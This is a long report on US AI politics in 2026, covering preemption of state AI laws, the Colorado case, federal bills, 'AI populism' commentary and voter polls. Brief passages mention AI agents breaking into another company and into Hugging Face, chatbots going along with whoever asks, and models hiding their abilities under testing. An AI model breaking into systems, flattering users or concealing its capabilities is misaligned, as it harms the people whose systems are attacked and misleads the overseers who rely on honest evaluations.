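The order covers BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states have paid to build their networks. The delayed funds came to about $20 billion, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), or an average of $400 million a state. The total is 40 times the sum in Cruz's bill.

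Trump's order had a weaker legal basis, however. Congress can attach conditions to its grants if it makes them clear, as Cruz's version would have done. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that the order instead relies on the parts of the 2021 broadband law about approving states' plans and using the funds. Congress wrote that law to expand internet access, and nothing in it concerns state AI laws.

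A doubtful threat can still deter a state that would rather not test it. In Louisiana, a solidly Republican state, AI bills stopped moving in the spring of 2026 after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding, according to *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). New Mexico was waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its grant. Its broadband director told legislators in June that no current state law seemed to conflict with the order, but that new AI rules could put the money at risk (Davis, 2026, *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*).

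The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous state laws by March 11, but its guidance was still pending in late May. The delay may have made the threat more effective, because without a list, legislatures have to guess what to keep out of their bills.

### Colorado

The order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or the sexes but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity.

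The government's argument did not rest on preemption. A ruling for the government would have threatened other state laws on AI discrimination, but probably not laws on chatbots or safety reports.

No court ruled on the question. Colorado's attorney general joined a request to suspend the case's deadlines, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature then replaced the act with a milder one based mainly on notifying people, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

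Trump's lawyers may have hurried Colorado, but the state was already open to narrowing its AI law. Polis, a Democrat, had publicly supported the ten-year bar, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and a state working group had proposed a narrower law in March, before xAI sued.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

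States have meanwhile kept legislating, enacting 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. They can also use older laws. In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he called the company a "public nuisance". Public nuisance is an old legal concept that states have used against polluters and opioid makers, and an override of state AI laws might not affect it.

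### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have a better case than the 99–1 vote suggests. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), they want to keep rules consistent, avoid legal fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in New York can change what Texans get, even though they can't vote there. New York's RAISE Act imposes audit and transparency rules on the largest models. In a letter described by S&P Global, Republican congressmen Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy objected that the act makes the state a "de facto national regulator."

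Compliance is also a real cost, particularly for a start-up that can't afford lawyers who know fifty sets of rules. A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere if the rules differ only in strictness. But no single product can comply everywhere if one state requires chatbots to check users' identity documents and another forbids collecting them. Ambrose (2026) warned of a patchwork of state rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, after counting nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors light regulation.

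This is a good argument for a national rule, but it does little to support the 2025 bar on state AI laws, which didn't include one. Ten years was also a very long time to give Congress when ChatGPT was not yet three years old.

Congress has since produced more serious proposals. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

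In July the two joined a narrower bill taken from that draft, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, whereas the White House Accord relies on promises. In return, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their protections for children.

On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one, but developers in California would have to meet the federal deadline.

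| Federal approach | Deadline in New York | Deadline in California |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 72 hours | 15 days |
| One national rule | 7 days | 7 days |
| A federal floor | 72 hours | 7 days |
| The 2025 bar, in a state that took the money | No enforceable deadline | No enforceable deadline |

A floor would protect more people, but companies would still have to keep track of New York's laws, so supporters of preemption would lose much of what they wanted. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so Trahan's version may well pass there, but it would also need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

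### Blocking a law and passing one

The opponents of the 2025 bar didn't have to settle questions like these, because they only had to agree that Cruz's text was bad. If they won, the law stayed as it was. An ordinary bill has to pass the House, usually get 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto, and at each stage somebody can object to the details. Supporters of preemption face that problem when they try to write a national rule, as do Sanders and Bannon whenever they ask for new limits on AI companies.

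Children's safety is the fairest test, because almost everyone in Congress wants to be seen protecting children. The Kids Online Safety Act, from Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. In June 2026 the House overwhelmingly passed its own package, and in August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Blackburn–Blumenthal bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers do not seem to have settled their differences since.

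Preemption has also been part of that disagreement. A House draft from December 2025 would have overridden many related state laws. It also dropped the Senate bill's "duty of care", which would make platforms take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. Parents who wanted a federal law could therefore have lost a stronger state law.

Three bills on chatbots have bipartisan sponsors, but the sponsors disagree about how to protect children, so a senator could sincerely support that goal and still vote against two of the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. The Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Andy Kim would allow them with parental safeguards, but forbid them to encourage self-harm or have romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*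 (2026). The third bill, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, focuses on child safety, privacy and parental control.

Left and right do sometimes pass a law together. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Cruz wrote it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the House passed it 409–2. The harm was easy to define, the remedy was simple, and the law put little burden on AI developers, none of which is true of a ban on superintelligence.

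State legislatures may be easier to influence, and the coalition launched at the assembly planned to focus on them in January. But McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were helping to draft state chatbot rules while trying to exempt some of their own main products.

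## What commentators made of "AI populism"

Left and right could block a proposal together without agreeing on a better one. After the assembly, commentators argued about what sort of politics this was, and many called it "AI populism". Some welcomed it as a return of the old revolt against big business, while others thought it was a panic or would help the far right.

### What populism means

Political scientists use the word "populism" more narrowly than most people do. The Dutch scholar Cas Mudde defined it in 2004 as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should carry out the people's general will. Mudde calls this ideology "thin". It defines the elite as the enemy but doesn't settle policy on taxes, borders or other issues, so a populist has to take those positions from a fuller ideology such as socialism or nationalism.

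That describes September 15 rather well. Sanders and Bannon named the same elite but took their remedies from the socialist left and the nationalist right, respectively. They fit less well with the stricter definition of Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who thinks populists claim that they alone represent the people, which would have been hard for either man to do while sharing a program with the other.

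The Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau was more interested in how populists assemble "the people." e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* outlines his account, in which populists link unsatisfied demands that have little in common into a "chain of equivalence" against a shared elite enemy. The parents at the assembly wanted safer chatbots, the union leaders wanted secure jobs and the people on the bus tour wanted a say over data centers. Their shared enemy was the AI companies. Laclau thought such a chain could be good for democracy, but it is fairly easy to break, because a company can satisfy one group and leave the others with fewer allies. For example, an AI company can address the complaints of a data center's neighbors by paying for its own power plant, without making its chatbots any safer.

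The best-known definition of AI populism comes from the technology writer Jasmine Sun, whose *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) called it a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a technology. AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to lay people off and watch them. It hardly matters to AI populists whether they personally find ChatGPT useful.

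By this definition, many of the people in the data center fights are not AI populists. A household that would accept a data center if its electricity bill fell is only bargaining, and Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation". *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a Substack essay, quotes Sun's definition and doubts that most people are forming a new worldview about AI. In its view, people were already angry at elites, and AI is the latest thing elites have done to anger them.

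*As the US Midterms Approach* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests thinking of AI politics as populism against institutionalism instead of humans against machines. According to the essay, complaints that AI insults human dignity have philosophical merit but don't seem to sway many voters. Sanders is hard to place in this scheme because his complaint is populist but his main remedy, a new federal department with a board of experts, is institutional.

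### Reich's argument

Robert Reich gave the subject its plainest headline in *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a column that The Mining Journal, a Michigan newspaper, printed eight days after the assembly. His argument has four steps:

1. The most potent force in American politics is fury at a system that seems rigged against working people.
2. Both parties have mostly kept that fury away from the corporate elites who fund their campaigns. Trump's Republicans aimed it at immigrants and other scapegoats, and most Democrats aimed it at Trump.
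3. Workers can now see that they are losing out to giant corporations, and AI is about to make inequality much worse.
4. AI has therefore become "Exhibit A", and the parties' reluctance to attack corporate elites may be ending.

The argument's only statistic supports the third step. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Reich wrote that the share of the economy going to workers as wages had fallen to a record low of 52.9% by mid-2026, from above 65% in 1947. That is roughly in line with the bureau's earlier data, which showed a record low of 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

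His description of the number is a little loose, though. The number covers businesses outside farming, not the total economy, and it includes benefits such as health insurance as well as wages. Part of the rest replaces worn-out equipment and part goes to the government in taxes, so not all of it goes to "investors, business owners, and corporate profits".

More importantly, much of the fall came between about 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT. So the figure is good evidence that workers had a grievance, but not that AI caused it. That is consistent with Reich's claim that AI is a new example of what workers were already angry about. But he also predicts that AI will reduce jobs and wages, and he needs evidence for that like Edlich and Slok's findings on pay, which are more recent and much less settled.

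Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* reached a similar view more cautiously. Josh Marshall, the site's founder, had noticed hostility to AI across age groups and parties, including among people who follow little political news. He wondered how much of it was "anti-oligarchic sentiment", a reaction to a few men with over $100 billion each deciding everyone's future. Marshall also warned that a logical explanation can have very little to do with what the public feels. His warning applies to Reich's first step too, since people who dislike AI because of their electricity bills might dislike it just as much if a charity owned the data center.

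AI may also not be voters' main grievance, even if they cheer a speech about AI oligarchs. The day before the midterm elections, Political Wire's *How Democrats Are Reclaiming the Politics of Populism* (2026) quoted Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker, who thought data centers and Elon Musk's move into politics had made concentrated wealth an especially sharp issue that year. But he considered it "even more" significant that Trump's tariffs and the Iran war had pushed up prices.

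Another reason to expect the anger to grow is that AI threatens workers whose jobs earlier machines didn't threaten. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Gultasli's interview for a website on populism, the political scientist Anastasopoulos suggested that AI could bring highly skilled workers into the backlash against elites. They would fit in awkwardly, because right-wing populists in particular often count lawyers, professors and programmers as part of the elite, and a programmer who loses a $200,000 job may not get much sympathy from a nurse who earns half that.

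### Which elite, and which party

Reich's second step leaves out how the right came to choose a different enemy. Meyerson (2026) told that history in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect. The farmers and workers of the 1890s were angry at the robber barons, and the same anger drove the New Deal in the 1930s. After the Second World War, when prosperity was widely shared, the right began to direct that anger at a cultural elite instead. Joseph McCarthy attacked Ivy League diplomats, and George Wallace mocked "pointy-headed bureaucrats". In the late 1980s, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater described this change of target as a foundation of conservative success. Pat Buchanan made the defeat of the cultural elite his main theme in 1992, and Meyerson sees Trump as Buchanan's successor.

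Meyerson thinks the target may now be moving back, because the capitalism that Republicans deregulated has produced a new set of oligarchs. Unlike Reich's account, this explains how Bannon could spend years attacking liberal elites and then sound like Sanders, since he had changed only his targets and not his style.

It is less clear that the parties are following. Republicans are split. Blackburn and Roy spoke at the assembly, but Trump, the party's leader, disagrees with Bannon. He called the danger a hoax and later hosted the companies' leaders for lunch.

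Trump's answer was also populist in form. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), published in The American Conservative the day after the assembly, described it. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and he blamed the hoax on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". His allies were meanwhile trying out effective altruism as a villain. The movement, which is strong around San Francisco, tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Bannon and the president's allies both warned the same audience about a small, rich, secretive group, which Bannon said was forcing AI on them and the allies said was scaring them away from it.

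*Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, asked whether Democrats would embrace "the new AI-fueled economic populism" or give in to "the siren song of big money". Democrats could do both, because a politician can attack oligarchs in a speech and still take their money. A better test is whether a Democrat votes for something that costs a donor a lot.

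Economic populism is also vague enough for almost any Democrat to embrace. In *Is It Time For A Populist Revolution?* (2026), an Inequality Media video with the former trade commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, Reich defined it as rebalancing the economy "to work for the many, not the few."

In April, Hayward (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* that few progressives were as alert as Sanders to how AI would remake politics. Hayward described a video in which Sanders sits in a dark room and asks Anthropic's Claude, on an iPhone, what AI is for. Claude replies, "Money, senator." The exchange was good theater, but the answer is weak evidence because chatbots tend to go along with whoever is asking.

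By December the Democratic Party had at least adopted the language of populism. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said Democrats were "united on economic populism". Reich (2026) replied in a short post on December 2 that this would require getting money out of politics, ending corporate welfare, breaking up monopolies, and providing Medicare for All and universal childcare. He didn't mention AI. Breaking up monopolies would affect the AI companies, but the rest of the list could have come from Sanders's 2016 campaign.

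Sun thinks "because AI" is becoming what "because China" used to be in Washington. Nobody knows how far AI will go, so people can use it to justify whatever policy they already wanted. Sanders uses it to argue for public health insurance, and the Pentagon uses it to argue for control over private technology. A policy can still be right if its supporters wanted it beforehand, but listeners should ask whether AI adds anything to the argument. For Medicare for All, it does only if many people are about to lose insurance they get through their jobs.

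Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) called for an organised movement against the "AI oligarchs" and cited history as proof that Americans can build one. The People's Party of the 1890s is a mixed precedent. It grew out of farmers' alliances with more than a million members and won about 8.5% of the presidential vote in 1892, but had largely dissolved into the Democratic Party within a few years. Two of its demands, a federal income tax and the direct election of senators, were met in 1913. So far the AI campaign, with its bus tour and coalition of 50 organisations, is much less organised than the People's Party was.

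### Conservatives and libertarians against the alliance

In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), the columnist Josh Hammer called AI populism a moral panic. He argued that both parties were unpopular before the midterms and needed a scapegoat, and that the AI companies' leaders had supplied one by frightening the public about their own product. The Patriot Post reprinted the column with a summary of its advice, which was to show leadership and not "pander to the mob" (The Patriot Post, 2026).

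Hammer's evidence of a panic is weaker than it looks. He contrasts a September Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", with a December 2025 poll that found them evenly divided about data centers, and calls the difference "quite a sea change". But the polls asked about different things, so they don't show that opinion changed. A fear also counts as a moral panic, in the sense that the sociologist Stanley Cohen made famous in the 1970s, only if it is out of proportion to the threat. More than 1,000 AI agents broke into another company in July, so "baseless" is hard to defend, even if a fear of extinction goes far beyond that incident.

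Hammer's other point is better. He accused Musk of "regulatory capture", in which companies use regulation for their own benefit, and asked why anyone should trust executives who say their product may kill everyone. Bannon has almost the same suspicion, and both conservatives think the executives are exploiting the fear. Hammer concludes that the public should calm down, while Bannon concludes that it should stop the executives. Their shared premise doesn't favor either conclusion, because executives can exploit the fear whether or not the danger is real.

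The warnings are also a problem for the populists, because in most populist stories the elite hides the danger from the people. Here some of the elite were announcing it, and Nicastro counted nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies who had backed a slowdown. Bannon answered that the oligarchs had finally been forced to admit their lies. That is possible, but Amodei had been warning about the dangers in public for years.

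Libertarians objected more to the proposed remedies than to the populist mood. *Reason*'s editor in chief argued in *No One Can Control the Future* (Mangu-Ward, 2026) that the title applied to "Bernie Sanders on AI" in particular. Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument about economic planning, which was that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. The argument works well against Sanders's plan to have a government commission vote half the shares of every big AI company, but less well against a ban. Forbidding one dangerous thing, such as nerve gas, takes far less knowledge than running an industry or predicting its future.

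Earlier in the year, Soave (2026), in *Weekend With Bernie*, had put Sanders and the California congressman Ro Khanna "firmly in the we're-doomed camp", after Sanders told Stanford students that the country was entering the most dangerous moment in its modern history. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* presented Sanders himself as the danger. This criticism has some merit. Anyone who worries about a few people controlling AI should also worry about who would control the department that licenses it, as Gary Marcus did when he imagined a president using the rules to punish a company. But power would be concentrated either way, and voters can at least remove a president.

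Not every believer in small government agreed. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative was surprised to agree with Sanders about how little attention AI was getting. The article argued that the real divide is "citizens versus the systems built to control them", not left versus right. Reich and Bedoya's video makes nearly the same point, that the struggle "isn't left versus right" but about who has power. But for a believer in limited government, the systems that control citizens surely include federal agencies, which Reich wants to strengthen. The two sides can agree in opposing an "elite" only if they don't specify who belongs to it.

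### The argument over sharing a platform

The harshest criticism of the assembly came from the far left. Joseph Kishore of the World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right." He argued that anger at Trump and the whole political establishment was growing, and that Sanders and the union leaders shared a platform with Bannon and Amy Kremer to confuse that opposition and steer it in a reactionary direction. He pointed out that Blackburn, another speaker, has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships." He also argued that FLI depends on money from the same billionaires its speakers attack.

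The funding charge doesn't prove much. Musk's money came in FLI's first years, and Buterin doesn't run an AI company. FLI's program would stop Musk from building what he is trying to build, so if he was buying influence, he got little for his money. The nastiest detail in Kishore's article concerns Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication that spreads conspiracy theories about Jews. FLI did offer the publication's foundation a $100,000 grant in 2022, but dropped it before paying anything, and explained in January 2023 that it had rejected the grant after looking further into the group. That answers the charge of funding extremists, but the offer suggests that FLI wasn't always careful about whom it dealt with.

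The argument about legitimation deserves a more serious answer because it has research behind it. The political scientist Vicente Valentim has argued that many people hold radical-right views privately and start to express them once they see that others find them acceptable. If he is right, seeing radical-right figures in respectable company can make people much more willing to express those views.

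But it should matter most for people whom the public doesn't yet know or accept. Bannon has already worked in the White House, and the movement he speaks for runs the government, so one more speech can't have added much to his standing. Kremer is a better example for Kishore's argument, since a Democrat who knows her only from the data center campaign might never learn about her part in January 6, as happened to Renee Spaziani in Kenilworth.

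The participants defended appearing together by saying that AI matters more than their other quarrels. The organisers billed the day as a meeting of "different political perspectives", Sanders called AI regulation neither progressive nor conservative, and Bannon said they had to get above partisanship. Weingarten gave a more practical reason, that a union alone can't frighten many lawmakers. They weren't replying to Kishore, whose article came out afterwards, but together their arguments make a decent reply. Any law on AI will need Republican votes. Sanders also gave up very little to appear, and he insulted Trump on stage in front of Trump's supporters.

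The practical defense is stronger for Blackburn and Roy, who can vote on a bill, than for Bannon, who can't. His value is his audience, which helped defeat Blackburn's deal on state AI laws in 2025. A Democrat who wanted Republican votes but no dealings with Bannon could have worked with the two lawmakers without him, though fewer people might then have called their offices.

Some conservatives also objected to the shared stage. The summary of Leonard's article *The unholy alliance against American progress on AI* (2026) said of the agreement between Sanders, Bannon and Weingarten, "That should tell you something." How much their agreement shows depends on the reasons for it. When three people reach a conclusion because they share a prejudice, the third adds little evidence. But these three disagree about nearly everything else, so their agreement is, if anything, mild evidence that they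 have noticed something real.

Sanders and Bannon gave separate speeches and signed nothing together that day, so the pairing was less close than some headlines suggested. One Washington Examiner headline used the phrase "love-in" (Crilly, 2026, *What did a progressive and a MAGA warrior make of Bernie*).

### What the crowd might do to safety policy

People who work on AI safety had wanted public attention for years, and some of them grew nervous when it came. Sun said in April that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it, and predicted that most of the people who regulate or protest against AI will now be interested in how it affects causes they already have.

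The worry is that popular pressure may produce measures that feel good but do little. Such pressure favors what many people want, and some of the most useful safety measures, such as testing whether a model can hide its abilities, have no natural supporters outside the field. Sun's friends in the industry make this criticism of data center bans, which they think will just push construction abroad.

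Sun thinks they are probably right about that but miss the point. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say over the technology, so they use whatever leverage they have, such as building permits. Sun also blames the safety field, which spent years on extinction and dismissed concerns about jobs and mental health. In early 2025, one safety person told Sun, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

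*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the optimistic side. It argues that the populist movement is happening anyway, so the question is whether safety advocates can use it, and that they will have to accept some "ideological discomfort" to do so. It says a conservative president passed the Civil Rights Act because a movement pushed him, but Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, was a Democrat who was liberal on most domestic matters. The actual history supports the post's argument better, because 27 Republican senators joined 44 Democrats to end debate after Southern Democrats had blocked the bill for weeks.

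The record since 2025 also gives this side some support. Technically careful proposals for audits and incident reports have made no progress in Congress, and the one lopsided victory over the industry, on state AI laws, came after Bannon's listeners started phoning. But that victory preserved existing laws, which didn't require supporters to know what a good audit looks like.

Popular anger can also turn violent. Sun wrote the essay after two attacks on Sam Altman's home in four days, one with a Molotov cocktail and one with a gun. Nobody was hurt. The same month, a councilman in Indiana who had approved a data center woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The 20-year-old who threw the Molotov cocktail had joined an online group for people who want to pause AI and had called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths". Sun doesn't claim to know his motive or blame safety campaigners.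 Still, a speaker who tells a large audience that a handful of men are gambling with everyone's children should assume a few listeners will take it literally.

Sun's own proposal is a "grand bargain" that answers the public's main fears and shares out the gains, though Sun admits not knowing what it would contain. It rests on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's argument that people accept technologies that let them do something new, such as the telescope, but fight those that do work they are already paid for, such as the power loom. If Frey is right, better public relations won't help the AI companies much, but sharing the money might. OpenAI seemed to be thinking along these lines in the spring, when it published a policy paper in which it suggested higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour week and criticised the concentration of wealth in "firms like OpenAI".

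### Different remedies, and the precedent of trade

The Norwegian left-wing newspaper Klassekampen published a report by Grasaas-Stavenes (2026) titled *Bernie Sanders og Steve Bannon har en felles fiende* ("Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have a common enemy"). According to its summary, both men fear AI, but their solutions are completely different.

This is what one would expect from Mudde's definition, and it is probably the most accurate short description of the event. "Completely different" is a slight overstatement, though, because both men had backed a halt to new data centers and opposed the bar on state AI laws, and both reject bailouts.

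Left and right have had a common enemy before. From the early 1990s, unions, Ralph Nader and Sanders fought the big trade agreements alongside Pat Buchanan and the billionaire Ross Perot. The left said the deals let companies chase cheap labor and escape environmental rules. Buchanan said they gave away American sovereignty and factories. Both blamed an elite in Washington and on Wall Street, and both were up against the leaders of the two main parties. (Reich was in the cabinet that pushed the first of these deals through.)

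| Years | The fight | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | NAFTA, the agreement with Canada and Mexico | The alliance lost in the House, 234–200, with Sanders voting no |
| 1997–98 | "Fast track", which stops Congress from amending trade deals | The alliance won; President Clinton pulled the bill, and the House later rejected it |
| 2000 | Permanent normal trade relations with China | The alliance lost in the House, 237–197 |
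| 2015–17 | The Trans-Pacific Partnership with 11 countries | The alliance won; Congress never approved it, and Trump withdrew |
| 2019–20 | The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA | The alliance split; the AFL-CIO supported it, and Sanders voted no |

They shared platforms as well. In April 2000 Buchanan spoke at a Teamsters union rally in Washington against the China bill. But the alliance never became a party or even a joint campaign. Buchanan and Nader ran against each other for president that November, when Buchanan won about 0.4% of the vote and Nader under 3%.

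Sixteen years later, Trump won the presidency with a view of trade similar to Buchanan's. In January 2017, with Bannon as his chief strategist, he took the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership with a single memorandum. Sanders said he was glad the deal was dead and offered to work with Trump on a new trade policy. This may be part of why Bannon puts so much faith in executive action. But abandoning an agreement that Congress had never approved is about the easiest thing a president can do alone, whereas limiting AI companies would require new rules.

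Once the deals were gone, the allies had to decide what should replace them, and the right's answer won because the right held the White House. Unions got stronger labor rules into the USMCA, but Trump's main policy became tariffs on nearly every country. Sanders had long supported targeted tariffs but opposed these as far too broad. Wallace-Wells blamed the same tariffs for the rising prices that left Trump open to a populist attack in 2026.

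## Polls, campaign money and the November 2026 elections

If AI populism is as strong as its admirers and critics think, voters in both parties should want curbs on AI companies and should punish politicians who side with the industry. Polls support the first prediction fairly well, but the second is harder to test. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, and they won in states where AI groups had spent almost nothing as well as in states where AI was a campaign issue.

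### FLI's poll and its wording

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 1,004 likely voters from web panels on February 19 and 20, 2026, two weeks before it released the declaration. Respondents read two descriptions of how AI might develop and picked the one they preferred. According to FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 80% chose human control with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Those who chose human control included 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Donald Trump's.

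People on web panels often click through surveys quickly. FLI gave less weight to respondents who did badly on attention checks, some of which asked about politicians and policies that don't exist. It also weighted the sample to match the 2024 electorate.

Weighting makes a poll less precise, because some answers count for much more than others. The usual margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size:

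0.98 ÷ √1,004 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

FLI gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people. That is still precise enough to show which answer is more common, because the two are 70 points apart.

The wording of the two descriptions matters more. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for the harm they do. In the second, AI develops quickly, the country avoids "heavy rules", safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works.

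The first description offers nearly every voter something they want. If 30 of 100 voters cared only about children, 30 only about monopolies and 20 only about privacy, all 80 would choose it, although no single promise would matter to more than 30 of them. In that case, FLI would have built its majority much as Laclau thought populists build "the people".

The first description also leaves out the arguments Trump and Speaker Johnson make against a pause, that strict rules might delay a medical discovery or help a Chinese company catch up. An industry pollster could probably get a large majority too by offering a choice between "American leadership in AI with sensible safeguards" and "letting Washington bureaucrats decide what gets invented".

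FLI partly addressed the first problem by also testing the promises separately. Voters preferred human control to more independence for AI by 77% to 11%, and legal responsibility for AI companies to lighter accountability by 72% to 15%. The narrowest margin was on monopolies, where 69% wanted to prevent them and share the benefits, and 16% thought concentration was natural. But FLI also wrote those pairs of options, and it was testing ideas from its own declaration.

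FLI asked people whether they agreed with each of the declaration's principles. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with prohibiting it until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. The other 22% had no clear view, and many of the rest had probably never thought about the question. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they haven't thought about, and pairing opposed statements is meant to reduce this tendency. The result therefore shows that a conditional ban sounds reasonable to most voters, but it doesn't show that they already wanted one.

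### How the parties compare

Gallup had asked a fairer question in the spring of 2025, in a survey of 3,128 adults conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%.

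Gallup's result is almost exactly the same as FLI's, even though Gallup had no declaration to promote and gave a downside for each option. FLI's wording therefore probably didn't create the majority. But Gallup asked about keeping rules, and people who want to keep rules may not want a halt.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew also asked people that year how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

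| Poll and answer | Democrats (FLI: Harris voters) | Republicans (FLI: Trump voters) |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, February 2026: human control and strong oversight | 89% | 73% |
| Gallup, spring 2025: keep safety rules even if AI slows down | 88% | 79% |
| Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Pew, 2025: trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally worried and nearly agreed that there should be rules. Republicans had more trust in the government to do the job well, which is unusual for a party that favors small government. The most likely reason is that the president was a Republican. If so, Democrats might become the more trusting party under a Democratic president, and a new federal department for AI would lose one party's trust whenever the other took power. Sanders and Bannon have the same problem, since Sanders wants Congress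 in charge and Bannon wants Trump.

The Gallup and Pew surveys are from 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Concern about AI has probably not fallen since, given that most Americans in the Politico poll Josh Hammer cited thought AI could destroy humanity. But a person can believe that and still oppose Sanders's bill, perhaps because they think China would build the dangerous system anyway. And someone who supports the bill may care more about the price of food and vote for a candidate who opposes it.

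### What the organisers did next

The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched on the day of the assembly. Frank McCourt's organisation, Project Liberty, announced it in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. One of the coalition's projects is to develop campaigns with "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". The founders seem to recognise that worried voters don't automatically act.

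The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more nonpartisan than bipartisan. It lists five organisations on its steering committee: FLI, Project Liberty, the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Its members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance group at Oxford. These are foundations, research institutes and policy groups. The steering committee has no union, no church and nobody from the Trump movement, although all three were represented on the program at the Marriott.

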